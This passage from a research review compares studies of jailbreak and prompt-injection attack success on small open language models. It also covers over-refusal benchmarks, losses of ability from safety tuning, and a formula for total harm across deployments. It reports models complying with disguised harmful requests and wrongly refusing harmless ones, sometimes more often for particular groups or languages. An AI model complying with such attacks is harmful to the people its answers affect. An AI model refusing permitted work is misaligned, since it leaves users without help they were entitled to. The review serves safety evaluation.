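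An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, covered 63 models, of which 47.6 percent exceeded the 40 percent mark and 38.1 percent failed on plain requests. That version's abstract listed model size as one of the factors behind the failures, but its introduction reported little correlation between the two. The 2026 results support the introduction. The correlation between a model's size and its average success rate was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be due to chance.

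That weak correlation combines two opposite trends. Models with higher MMLU scores were much better at refusing plain requests (MMLU had a −0.71 correlation with the requests' success rate). They were worse at resisting attacks spread over several turns (+0.54) and attacks that use a long, elaborate template (+0.55). This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that stronger models can follow more kinds of disguised requests. Weak models often lost track of the request. Multi-turn attacks on the two MobiLlama models succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, although those models answered 53 and 64 percent of plain requests.

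Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison. StableLM 2 with 12 billion parameters answered 18.6 percent of plain questions, while two versions with 1.6 billion answered 75.7 and 61.4 percent. Its advantage was much smaller across all the attacks, where it averaged 51.4 percent and the smaller versions averaged 68.0 and 63.3 percent. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters averaged 40.6 percent, practically the same as the 4-billion-parameter version.

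Yi and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 4 billion parameters and three larger ones. They write that safety improves with size, and more clearly under attack, but their detailed results often show the opposite within model families. The success rate of disguised requests rises from 34.3 to 41.9 to 50.4 percent across Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and from 7.4 to 23.5 percent between the two small Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had the lowest success rate of all 16 models on plain requests and the highest on disguised ones. In Pal's test, however, plain requests ranked the models almost exactly as disguised ones did. Whether a simple test with plain requests can identify the weakest model therefore depends on which attacks it is meant to predict.

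Several models appear in more than one study. Their success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Yi and colleagues, plain | Yi and colleagues, disguised | Wang and colleagues, plain | Wang and colleagues, all attacks | Pal, plain | Pal, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0 | 7.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 16.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 39.3 | 10.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.9 | 34.3 | 12.9 | 40.5 | 11.8 | 70.8 |
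| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8 | 50.4 | 14.3 | 43.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 29.8 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 25.4 |

Disguised requests to the smallest Llama succeeded 7.4 percent of the time in one study and 65.6 percent in another. Different attacks explain only part of this gap. Wang and colleagues included one set of fixed, human-written disguises, similar to Pal's, that worked on the smallest Llama 7.4 percent of the time and on the smallest Qwen 14.9 percent. The studies also used different questions, judges and settings, any of which could be responsible. The order of the models also differed between studies, as the 3-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 1-billion one in Pal's test but less safe in the other two, with both plain and disguised requests.

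*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found no steady trend with size. The success rate of its strongest attacks peaked at 14 billion parameters among Qwen2.5 models, 9 billion among Qwen3.5 models and 12 billion among Gemma models. The paper suggests that larger models may be better at both understanding a complicated request and recognizing its intent, but it did not test this explanation. Pal also cites HarmBench, an earlier benchmark that found no link between size and safety within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

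*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found the sharpest differences between models of the same family. It tested ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompts, many of them written to override the model's instructions. Qwen3 failed on 71.3 percent of the prompts at 1.7 billion parameters and on none at 4 billion. Gemma 3 failed on 62.8 percent at 1 billion and on none at 4 billion. But the paper counted empty replies as safe, and some of the models with perfect scores often returned nothing. In a second test, with 73 prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 completed no replies, which suggests a technical fault. The same model answered 22.9 percent of Wang and colleagues' plain questions.

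Together, the studies give no good evidence that being smaller makes a 1-billion-parameter model easier to misuse than a 4-billion-parameter one. Models with 70 billion parameters or more looked considerably safer in Pal's test, but he could not separate the effect of their size from the effect of how he ran them.

### What more safety training does to a small model

Models of about the same size can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. Among those with about 1 billion parameters, Yi and colleagues found that TinyLlama complied with 63.8 percent of plain harmful requests, MobiLlama with 21.0 percent, MiniCPM with 14.5 percent and Llama 3.2 with 2.0 percent. Size can't explain that range. Neglect of safety training could, but these models also differ in their pretraining data and general ability.

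Comparisons between models of the same size and origin are more informative. DeepSeek made a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by training a small Qwen on the outputs of its much larger R1. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on this model, which succeeded 28.9 percent of the time on average. They also tested two models of the same size, made in a similar way but with added examples of reasoning about safety, and attacks on these succeeded 6.7 and 1.6 percent of the time. This shows that rates this low are possible in a very small model, although the two models might also refuse harmless requests more often.

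Later training can also undo earlier safety work. A 2-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM with only instruction tuning answered 18.6 percent of plain harmful questions. A version with an additional stage of preference training answered 45.7 percent. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of the pairs they compared. They suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusing. A developer that tests a small model after instruction tuning and then keeps training it may release a model much less safe than the one it tested.

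In the most direct test of added effort, Wang and colleagues took three of the weakest models, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trained them to refuse one kind of disguised request. The average success rate over all attacks fell from 58 to 10 percent. The attack they had trained against stopped working, and several similar ones almost did. Two attacks that rely on natural rewording still succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and the multi-turn attack worked almost as well as before. Safety training can therefore make a small model much safer, but someone still has to find the attacks it missed.

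An outside filter is less promising for models that run on phones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Meta's 1-billion-parameter filter roughly halved the success of most attacks, but it lowered the success of one elaborate template attack by only 2 percent. In Yi and colleagues' tests, attack success rates were close to zero with Meta's 8-billion-parameter filter, but that filter is larger than any of the small models they tested. They also used it to judge whether attacks had succeeded, so their count might have missed the kinds of unsafe replies that the filter tends to miss.

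### Phi-3.5-mini as a test of effort against size

Microsoft put an unusual amount of work into making its Phi models safe, so they are an obvious place to look for the effect of effort. It repeatedly red-teamed and retrained them in what it called a "break-fix" cycle. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* lists 17 people on the red team and 12 on the team that built the models. It also cautions that the finished models have "the same fundamental limitations as any modern language model".

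Phi-3.5-mini is a later member of the family. If effort matters more than size, it should do better than other small models, and in Pal's test it did. Disguised requests succeeded against it 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 51.2 percent for a Qwen model with almost twice as many parameters as Phi-3.5-mini. The rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 17.4 percent, only 8 points lower than Phi-3.5-mini's.

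This lead is uncertain because the judge may have wrongly counted incoherent replies as successes. Pal's corrected rates are 16.2 percent for Phi and 36.4 percent for Llama, which is still a difference of 20 points, although he writes that the lead does not survive the correction. Llama gave incoherent replies 17.4 percent of the time and Phi 9.2 percent. If the judge was wrong to count all of Llama's as successes but right to count Phi's, the rates would be 36.4 and 25.4 percent, a difference of 11 points. Pal would need a human check of many more replies to find where in this range the true difference lies.

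Pal's settings may also have favored Phi. It was the only small model that always chose the most likely next word by default, while Llama chose with some randomness. Yi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues turned this randomness off for every model, and Phi's lead on disguised requests is gone in their results. Yi and colleagues measured 29.8 percent for Phi and 23.5 percent for Llama, where lower is better. Wang and colleagues measured 36.1 percent for Phi and 39.3 percent for Llama over all attacks, but Phi did worse on the fixed disguises most like Pal's, at 28.0 percent to Llama's 16.9 percent. Phi was ahead on plain requests in all three studies, but by only 3 to 7 points.

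Pal also compared two of the models' internal activity when refusing and when complying. The two patterns stayed clearly distinct in Phi, even when requests were disguised, but became almost indistinguishable in the smallest Qwen. This might explain why Phi held up better, but Phi has more than seven times as many parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training effort from the effect of size.

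Meta also put its small Llama 3.2 models through several rounds of safety training, so they are a poor example of models that received little of it. Phi's training text was also selected with unusual care, which may have helped. The comparison shows at most that one well-tuned small model refuses plain requests a little better than another. The experiments that changed the training of models of the same size and origin are much stronger evidence that effort matters.

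### Testing one model in place of its siblings

A developer with several small models could save time by red-teaming only one of them if the results carried over to the others. Chang and colleagues tested how far such results carry over, using models that were as alike as possible. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, they took three base models of 1 billion parameters whose pretraining differed only in its random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models responded 20 times to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests.

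Chang and colleagues then calculated how closely pairs of models agreed on which requests they failed to refuse. The correlation was 0.984 for models made from the same base model, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Most of the disagreement therefore came from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data as well added little.

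Of 91 disguises, the one that worked best on a given model also worked best on another model from the same base 67 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the time on a model from a different pretraining run. This matters most to developers who want to know which attack to worry about.

Successful requests carry over between models better than the ranking of attacks does. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of requests that most often succeeded against one model and tried them on a model from another run, where the requests succeeded only about 7 percent less often. A developer can therefore reuse a red team's successful prompts on models from every run, which is easy to automate, though it can't assume that the models share the same worst weakness.

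If two versions of a chat model are built on the same base, most red-team results for one probably apply to the other. Models of different sizes in the same family usually come from separate pretraining runs and differ in ability, so their results may well match less closely than those of Chang and colleagues' models did. This is unconfirmed, because the study compared only models of equal size, none with more than 1 billion parameters. A developer that clears a small model by comparing it with a larger one should not assume that an attack that failed on the larger model will also fail on the small one.

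Testing a single model is also an unreliable way to choose between two collections of training data. When Chang and colleagues compared one model trained on each collection, they ranked the collections in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, with the correct order set by the average of all six models trained on each. A difference of a few points between two small models can easily be due to chance in their training.

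### When a harmful answer is too poor to matter

Attack success rates usually weight every harmful answer equally, but weak models give many answers that would be of no use to anyone. In most of the weaker families that Wang and colleagues tested, more than 40 percent of the word sequences in harmful answers were repetitions. The share was about 80 percent in the Dolly family and less than 5 percent in the two larger models. When asked how to hurt people, one version of TinyLlama just repeated a generic phrase. Wang and colleagues conclude that the poor quality of such answers greatly limits the harm they can do.

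Automated measures can miss this. Repetitive text is very predictable, so some of the worst answers scored well on standard fluency tests. The conclusion also doesn't apply to every small model. Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek's small reasoning models gave varied, readable answers, so researchers have to check quality for each model.

Whether a poor answer matters depends on what the person needs from it. A vague or garbled answer is useless to someone trying to make a weapon, and may even set them back. For harms of this kind, it makes sense to count an answer as harmful only if it reaches a certain level of detail, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

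Fraud requires less, because a scammer needs only one convincing message, can judge messages by reading them, and can run a small model as many times as necessary. If only one message in five is usable, the scammer has to generate five on average to get one. Malicious code is between these two cases, because an attacker can easily test it, but a weak model may never produce a working version of a complicated program.

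Some answers do harm without being accurate or well written. A reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves can be short, repetitive and crude, and the person reading it may be in no state to dismiss it. A judge that counts only detailed answers as harmful would wrongly mark such a reply as safe. Harassment doesn't depend much on good writing either, and repetition can be part of the abuse. Low-quality answers are therefore no reason to do less refusal training for these harms.

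Relying on a small model's poor answers for safety is also risky because answer quality can improve faster than refusal. In Pal's test, the share of incoherent replies fell from 31.1 percent for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 12.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one, while compliance with plain requests fell only from 11.8 to 8.8 percent. A developer that skips safety training because a small model's harmful answers are useless would have to recheck those answers for every new version.

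## Over-refusal and lost ability as costs of safety tuning

Some researchers argue that safety tuning harms small models more than large ones. A small model may have too little capacity to tell a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous, so refusal training could make it refuse many harmless requests too. It also starts with less general ability, so losing some could matter more. *EASE* (Shi, Wang et al., 2025) calls the lost performance "particularly problematic" for small models and concludes that extensive refusal training is impractical for them. If this is right, a developer has a reason to do less safety tuning on a small model even when the data is free.

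### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use figures of speech, such as "killing time". Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as weeds, or ask about crimes in video games. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful ones, written by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

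Röttger and colleagues' 2023 results are out of date, but they show that capacity isn't the only problem. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. When a question was about a game, the model usually identified this correctly but refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words. A Mistral model a tenth of the size fully refused only 0.8 percent, but it had almost no safety training and complied with even the most harmful questions.

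*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts that test for over-refusal. A model with few restrictions produced 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

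The voting used to filter OR-Bench lets some harmful prompts through. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8 percent would be harmful after it. A model that refuses almost nothing on OR-Bench may therefore be answering a few requests it should have refused.

### An audit of 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance together in 21 open models, none with fewer than 7 billion parameters. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Some of the OR-Bench results, in percent, were:

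| Model | Parameters | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.26 | 4.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 7 billion | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 32 billion | 0.13 | 15.69 |
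| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 7.88 | 0.00 |
| Airavata | 7 billion | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses harmless prompts is essentially no guide to how it handles harmful ones. If they are right, developers could reduce one failure without making the other worse.

But the near-zero correlation depends on a single model, Airavata from India, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.40, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones, although with 20 models this could be chance. Cui and colleagues found a much stronger trade-off among 32 models in 2024, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They used their hard subset and counted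 any answer to a harmful prompt as unsafe, whereas the audit accepted an answer if it was safe, for instance because it corrected a harmful premise.

Qwen2.5 7B seems to escape the trade-off, since it scores below 1 percent on both measures. But Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that it complied with 13 and 25 percent of the requests in two other harmful sets, compared with 7 and 4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On the Safety Gap Toolkit's biology questions, Qwen complied with 43 percent and Llama with none. The audit's harmful compliance rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Al Hasan and Biswas used a second judge model, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). So the over-refusal rates are the audit's most reliable result, and the claim that the two failures are independent is much weaker.

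### Who gets refused

If users sent 10,000 harmless requests that sound as risky as the ones in OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B would wrongly refuse about 1,112 of them and Qwen2.5 7B about 80. Llama's higher refusal rate did not make it measurably safer on OR-Bench, where one model complied with about two of some 600 harmful requests and the other with about one.

OR-Bench contains only prompts written to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than its results suggest. Cui and colleagues note that randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few. If one ordinary request in a hundred sounded as risky as the OR-Bench prompts, 10,000 requests would include 100 of them. Llama 3 8B would wrongly refuse about 11 of those 100, and Qwen2.5 7B about one.

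But some users are refused more often than others. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for is more likely to be refused than someone who asks for a recipe. Al Hasan and Biswas also tested harmless statements that mention demographic groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61 percent of them overall, but 16.32 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those about Latino people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The same kind of training also failed to prevent some harmful answers. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99 percent of the hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit.

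*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful text in neutral words, a task that content moderators might reasonably want done. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese. Text length didn't explain the refusals, but informal or idiomatic Spanish may, according to the paper.

An average over-refusal rate can hide differences between groups of users and between languages. A developer that considers a 1 percent rate acceptable should check whether those refusals mostly affect people from one group or people writing in one language.

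### Does a smaller model refuse more?

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the audit found slightly more over-refusal at 7 billion parameters than at 32 or 72 billion, but all three rates are below 1 percent. Over-refusal falls much more from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.3 70B, but those models differ in generation as well as size. Llama 3.1 8B is the same size as Llama 3 8B and refuses only a third as many harmless prompts, so Meta achieved most of that improvement without adding parameters.

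Earlier results are mixed. In Cui and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the smallest refused harmless prompts most often and the largest least often. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave personas to 16 smaller models, of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and set them tasks that included judging how offensive a text was. On that task, the Qwen model with the highest rate of false refusals was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, at 17.27 percent. The paper concludes that false refusals depend more on which model is used than on its size.

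None of these comparisons holds the safety training constant. Kim and Kim did, by giving base models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters the same 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They prepared the safety examples in several versions. In one, each answer had a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") followed by an explanation of the danger. In another, it had only the explanation. They then tested the models on harmless requests from XSTest and a similar set. The share that each model failed to answer properly, in percent, was:

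| Model | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 29 |

This is the best available test of the capacity argument, and it offers little support for it. When the data included stock refusals, a 2-billion-parameter model did as well as a 72-billion-parameter one. Only the Llama models improved noticeably with size. Removing one sentence from each safety example improved every model's score by 19 to 27 points, more than any increase in size did.

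All the rates are high, partly because safety examples made up 20 percent of the training set (compared with 5 percent for Olmo 3 Instruct) and partly because Kim and Kim counted half-refusals as refusals. The developers' released versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters failed to answer between 10 and 26 percent of the same questions.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock apology only to the roughly 51 examples that contained a particular word, such as "steal" or "shoot". The other examples had only explanations. Llama 3.1 8B then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word, though the share answered barely changed for "drug" and "kill". For "shoot", it fell from 88 to 72 percent. The model had learned to associate the word with the apology. Even a friendly fixed opening reduced the number of answers. When every safety example began with "Thank you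 for asking!", the model answered 45 percent of the harmless questions, compared with 65 percent without it.

Training on more bare refusals, with no explanation, makes over-refusal worse. When Kim and Kim increased the number of these examples from 256 to 2,048 for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 54 to 82 percent. When they trained it on explanations alone, the share stayed at about 35 percent. Explanations worked less well for other models, such as Qwen2.5 7B, whose over-refusal rate still rose from 29 to 44 percent.

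The method may make small models slightly less safe. Gemma 2 2B complied with 10 percent of one set of harmful requests after training on explanations only, and with 5 percent after training on the usual refusals. The figures for Qwen2.5 3B were 7 and 2 percent, while the difference for the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models was at most one percentage point. A developer might accept the added risk in exchange for 20 points less over-refusal, at least in a model whose harmful answers would add little to what people can already find, but probably shouldn't accept it for questions about self-harm.

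### How much ability a model loses

The belief that safety training weakens small models goes back at least to 2022, when Anthropic reported that preference training had lowered small models' scores on other tasks but helped large ones. That training rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Training methods have also changed a great deal since then.

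The largest recent losses come from reasoning models, and they aren't confined to small ones. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that others had trained to reason at length, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two sets. One paired each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, and the other contained long chains of reasoning about safety. The results, in percent, were:

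| Version of s1.1-32B | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After long safety reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After flat refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on the flat refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. Training on the long examples lowered the score by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. Huang and colleagues called this trade-off the safety tax.

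Smaller models can pay more of it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, gave the flat refusals to s1.1 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model's average fell from 57.8 to 18.5 percent and the larger one's from 68.4 to 47.0. One of the four tests differed between the models, but the three they shared show the same pattern:

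| Average on the three shared tests | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 67.4 | 82.3 |
| After the original examples | 20.9 | 56.0 |
| After examples in the model's own words | 58.2 | 73.4 |

With the original examples, the small model lost 47 points and the large one lost 26. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that small models lose more from safety tuning.

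The last row is evidence against this, though. Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model on text written by a person or another model, which pulls it away from its own way of reasoning. So they had each model rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them, and the losses fell to about 9 points at both sizes. The small model's extra losses therefore came almost entirely from the badly matched data rather than from safety tuning itself.

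Rewriting recovered 21 points for the 7-billion-parameter model on a second safety dataset, but only 3 points on a third. It also weakened the models' resistance to disguised requests. The 7-billion-parameter model handled 98.8 percent of these safely after the original training, but 91.2 percent after the rewritten version.

Ordinary chat models lose far less. Shi and colleagues gave three small models extra refusal training and measured general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics before and after. They compared this with EASE, their own method. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

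| Model | After refusal training | After EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.0 | −0.7 |

The smallest model lost the least. All three had already been through their developers' own training, so these figures measure only the loss from additional safety work. Even so, a loss of 1 to 3 points is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' view that extensive refusal training is impractical for small models.

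### Training that costs less

One way to protect a model's abilities is to change less of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction that it adds to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the new one is

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* is the number of independent directions in which it can move the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried this with flat refusals on reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models became about as safe as with full training and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. A rank of 1 was enough.

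The method did not work on the only very small model tested, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to the kind of ability at stake. In a simplified linear version of the problem, they prove that the share of the original ability lost is at most about Δ/*d*, where Δ is the number of directions in the correction beyond what the safety task needs and *d* is roughly the number of directions over which the ability is spread. With one surplus direction, an ability spread over 118 directions loses less than 1 percent, while one concentrated in 1.2 directions could lose 83 percent. They argue that reasoning is spread widely and that following simple instructions is not. That is plausible, but the model was both the only small one and the only one without reasoning training, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the kind of ability explains the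 failure.

LoRA can also change a model too little to make it safer. When Xie and colleagues used a compressed variant of it with the original flat refusals, their 7-billion-parameter model kept its reasoning ability, but its scores on three safety tests were identical to those from before training, which suggests that the training had barely changed it. With the rewritten examples, the same technique raised average safety from 38.3 to 98.7 percent without reducing reasoning ability. A developer that chooses LoRA to protect a small model's abilities therefore has to check that the model learned to refuse.

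Shi and colleagues took a different approach to address a problem that matters particularly on phones. Teaching a model to reason about safety before it answers makes it harder to fool, but the model then reasons before every answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the average answer to a simple common-sense question grew from 29 tokens to 317, which means a longer wait and more battery use on a phone.

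In EASE, the small model first learns safety reasoning from a larger teacher. Shi and colleagues then look for disguised requests that fooled the original model and train it to reason about requests like those. They mix in ordinary tasks and plainly harmful requests with direct answers, so that the model learns when reasoning is unnecessary. The common-sense answers shrank to 31 tokens, and the model resisted disguised requests better than it did when it reasoned about everything. But Shi and colleagues did not report over-refusal. A model trained to be suspicious of elaborate requests might well refuse harmless elaborate ones, and their tests of general ability would not reveal it.

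### What skipping safety tuning would save

A developer with a larger model in the same family already has most of what it needs to tune a smaller one, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3. A light round of tuning takes very little computing. Tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on Huang and colleagues' 1,000 examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, or at most two GPU-hours. Training even the smallest Llama 3.2 model took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

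The prompts are easier to reuse than the answers. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a small reasoning model can lose much of its ability if it trains directly on another model's replies, and replies from a larger model in the same family may have the same effect. When Shi and colleagues compared teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model worked better than larger ones, perhaps because its reasoning was simple enough to imitate. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did worse because it sometimes answered harmful requests, and filtering out those answers did not fix the problem. A developer can therefore keep the prompts and use a script, with some human checking, to generate new answers from the small model or one not much larger.

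Xie and colleagues found that training their 7-billion-parameter model on only ten flat refusals raised its average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3 percent, but reduced the share of XSTest's harmless questions it answered from 100 to 51.8 percent. Results from another safety dataset show that including harmless requests in the training data limits this over-refusal. The model answered 81.2 percent of the harmless questions after training on all 959 examples, which included both harmless and harmful requests, but only 43.8 percent after training on ten of the harmful examples alone.

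Most of the effort in safety tuning goes into checking whether it worked. After each round, a developer has to measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability, read a sample of the refusals, and adjust the data. XSTest has only 450 questions, so running it on a small model takes minutes. Reading the refusals takes longer, especially in several languages, and Microsoft's experience with Phi-3 suggests that one round will not be enough. A developer that skips safety tuning on a small model saves perhaps a few weeks of this work, and almost nothing in data or computing.

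## Everyday harms added up over many deployments

The value of those weeks of checking depends on how much harm the model would do without them. A model far too weak to help anyone build a weapon can still do a lot of harm in total. Copies of a small open model may run on millions of phones and laptops. If a few of them each day help write a scam or encourage someone's suicidal thoughts, the harm over a year may exceed that from a stronger model that refuses more often.

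### Total harm as a product

The earlier formula for expected harm was *n* × *c* × *u*. To show the effect of a model's reach, we can split *n*, the number of harmful requests, into two factors:

*T* = *R* × *s* × *c* × *u*

Here *R* is the number of requests that all copies of the model receive, and *s* is the share of them that are harmful. As before, *c* is the compliance rate and *u* is the harm each compliant answer adds. The values of *s*, *c* and *u* differ by kind of harm, so an analyst would have to calculate *T* for each kind and add the results.

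Even a low rate of harmful answers can produce a large number of them. Suppose a model's copies receive 100 million requests a day in total, and one in 10,000 is harmful. If the model complies with 16 percent of the harmful requests, it gives 1,600 harmful answers a day, or 584,000 a year.

How much a model's capability affects *u* depends on the harm. A rough ordering would be:

| Harm | What the model has to do | How much more harm a stronger model's answer does |
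|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | Write a sentence or two | Little or none |
| Sexual content about minors | Write simple prose | Little |
| Harassment | Write abuse in quantity | Little |
| Fraud | Write a convincing message, and sometimes keep up a conversation | Some |
| Simple malicious code | Write a short program that runs | A fair amount |
| Advanced intrusion | Plan and carry out many steps, adapting when one fails | A great deal |
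| Biological and chemical weapons | Supply expert knowledge reliably over a long project | A great deal |

Fraud covers the widest range of model capability. Almost any model can write a fake text message about an undelivered parcel, but a con that lasts for months requires one that can keep its story consistent. Political persuasion probably belongs close to fraud, given the experiment Puri cites in which 7-billion-parameter models did as well as many larger ones.

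Hacking tasks also vary widely in difficulty, and only the strongest models can do the hardest ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### The break-even point

In Pal's test of plain harmful requests, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 16.0 percent and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 3.4 percent. If the two models receive the same number of harmful requests, the small one does more total harm whenever

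0.160 × *u*small > 0.034 × *u*large

Dividing 0.034 by 0.160 gives about 0.21, so the small model does more total harm if one of its harmful answers does more than about 21 percent as much harm as one of the large model's.

A reply that encourages self-harm is about equally harmful from either model, so at these rates the small model would do 4.7 times as much harm. The harm from an answer about weapons depends much more on the model's capability. In the earlier ten-step example, the weaker model finished the task about a thousandth as often as the stronger one. If the harm per answer differed by that much, the small model would need to receive more than 200 times as many harmful requests to do as much harm as the large one.

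Fraud could be close to the break-even point. If only one in five of the small model's scam messages is usable, as in the earlier example, and all of the large model's are, a small-model answer does 20 percent as much harm, just under break-even. But the scammer will ask five times as often to compensate, which raises *R* and makes the small model's total harm much greater than the large model's. Scammers can also repeat requests that a model refuses, so the compliance rate is a better guide to harm from people who ask once than to harm from people who keep trying.

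The 21 percent break-even point is uncertain. Pal's results for plain requests to the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models give 15 percent. His results for disguised requests to the two Llama models give 27 percent, or 37 percent if we subtract every incoherent reply. The comparison reverses on the Safety Gap Toolkit's biology questions, where the same small Llama complied with 2 percent and the large one with 39 percent. There, a small-model answer would have to do almost 20 times as much harm as a large-model answer to break even. None of Pal's five categories covered self-harm or sexual content about minors, so a developer would need to measure compliance for those separately.

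The models are also unlikely to receive equal traffic. With unequal traffic, the small model does more total harm when

*u*small / *u*large > (*c*large / *c*small) × (*n*large / *n*small)

where *n* is the number of harmful requests each model receives, or *R* × *s*. With Pal's rates for the two Llama models, the break-even points are:

| Harmful requests to the small model for each one to the large model | Harm per small-model answer at break-even, as a share of the large model's |
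|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 percent |
| 1 | 21 percent |
| 4 | 5 percent |
| 10 | 2 percent |

Small models comply with harmful requests more often, but this adds little harm if they receive few such requests. If they receive most of them, they do more total harm than larger models unless their answers are almost harmless.

### What downloads reveal about traffic

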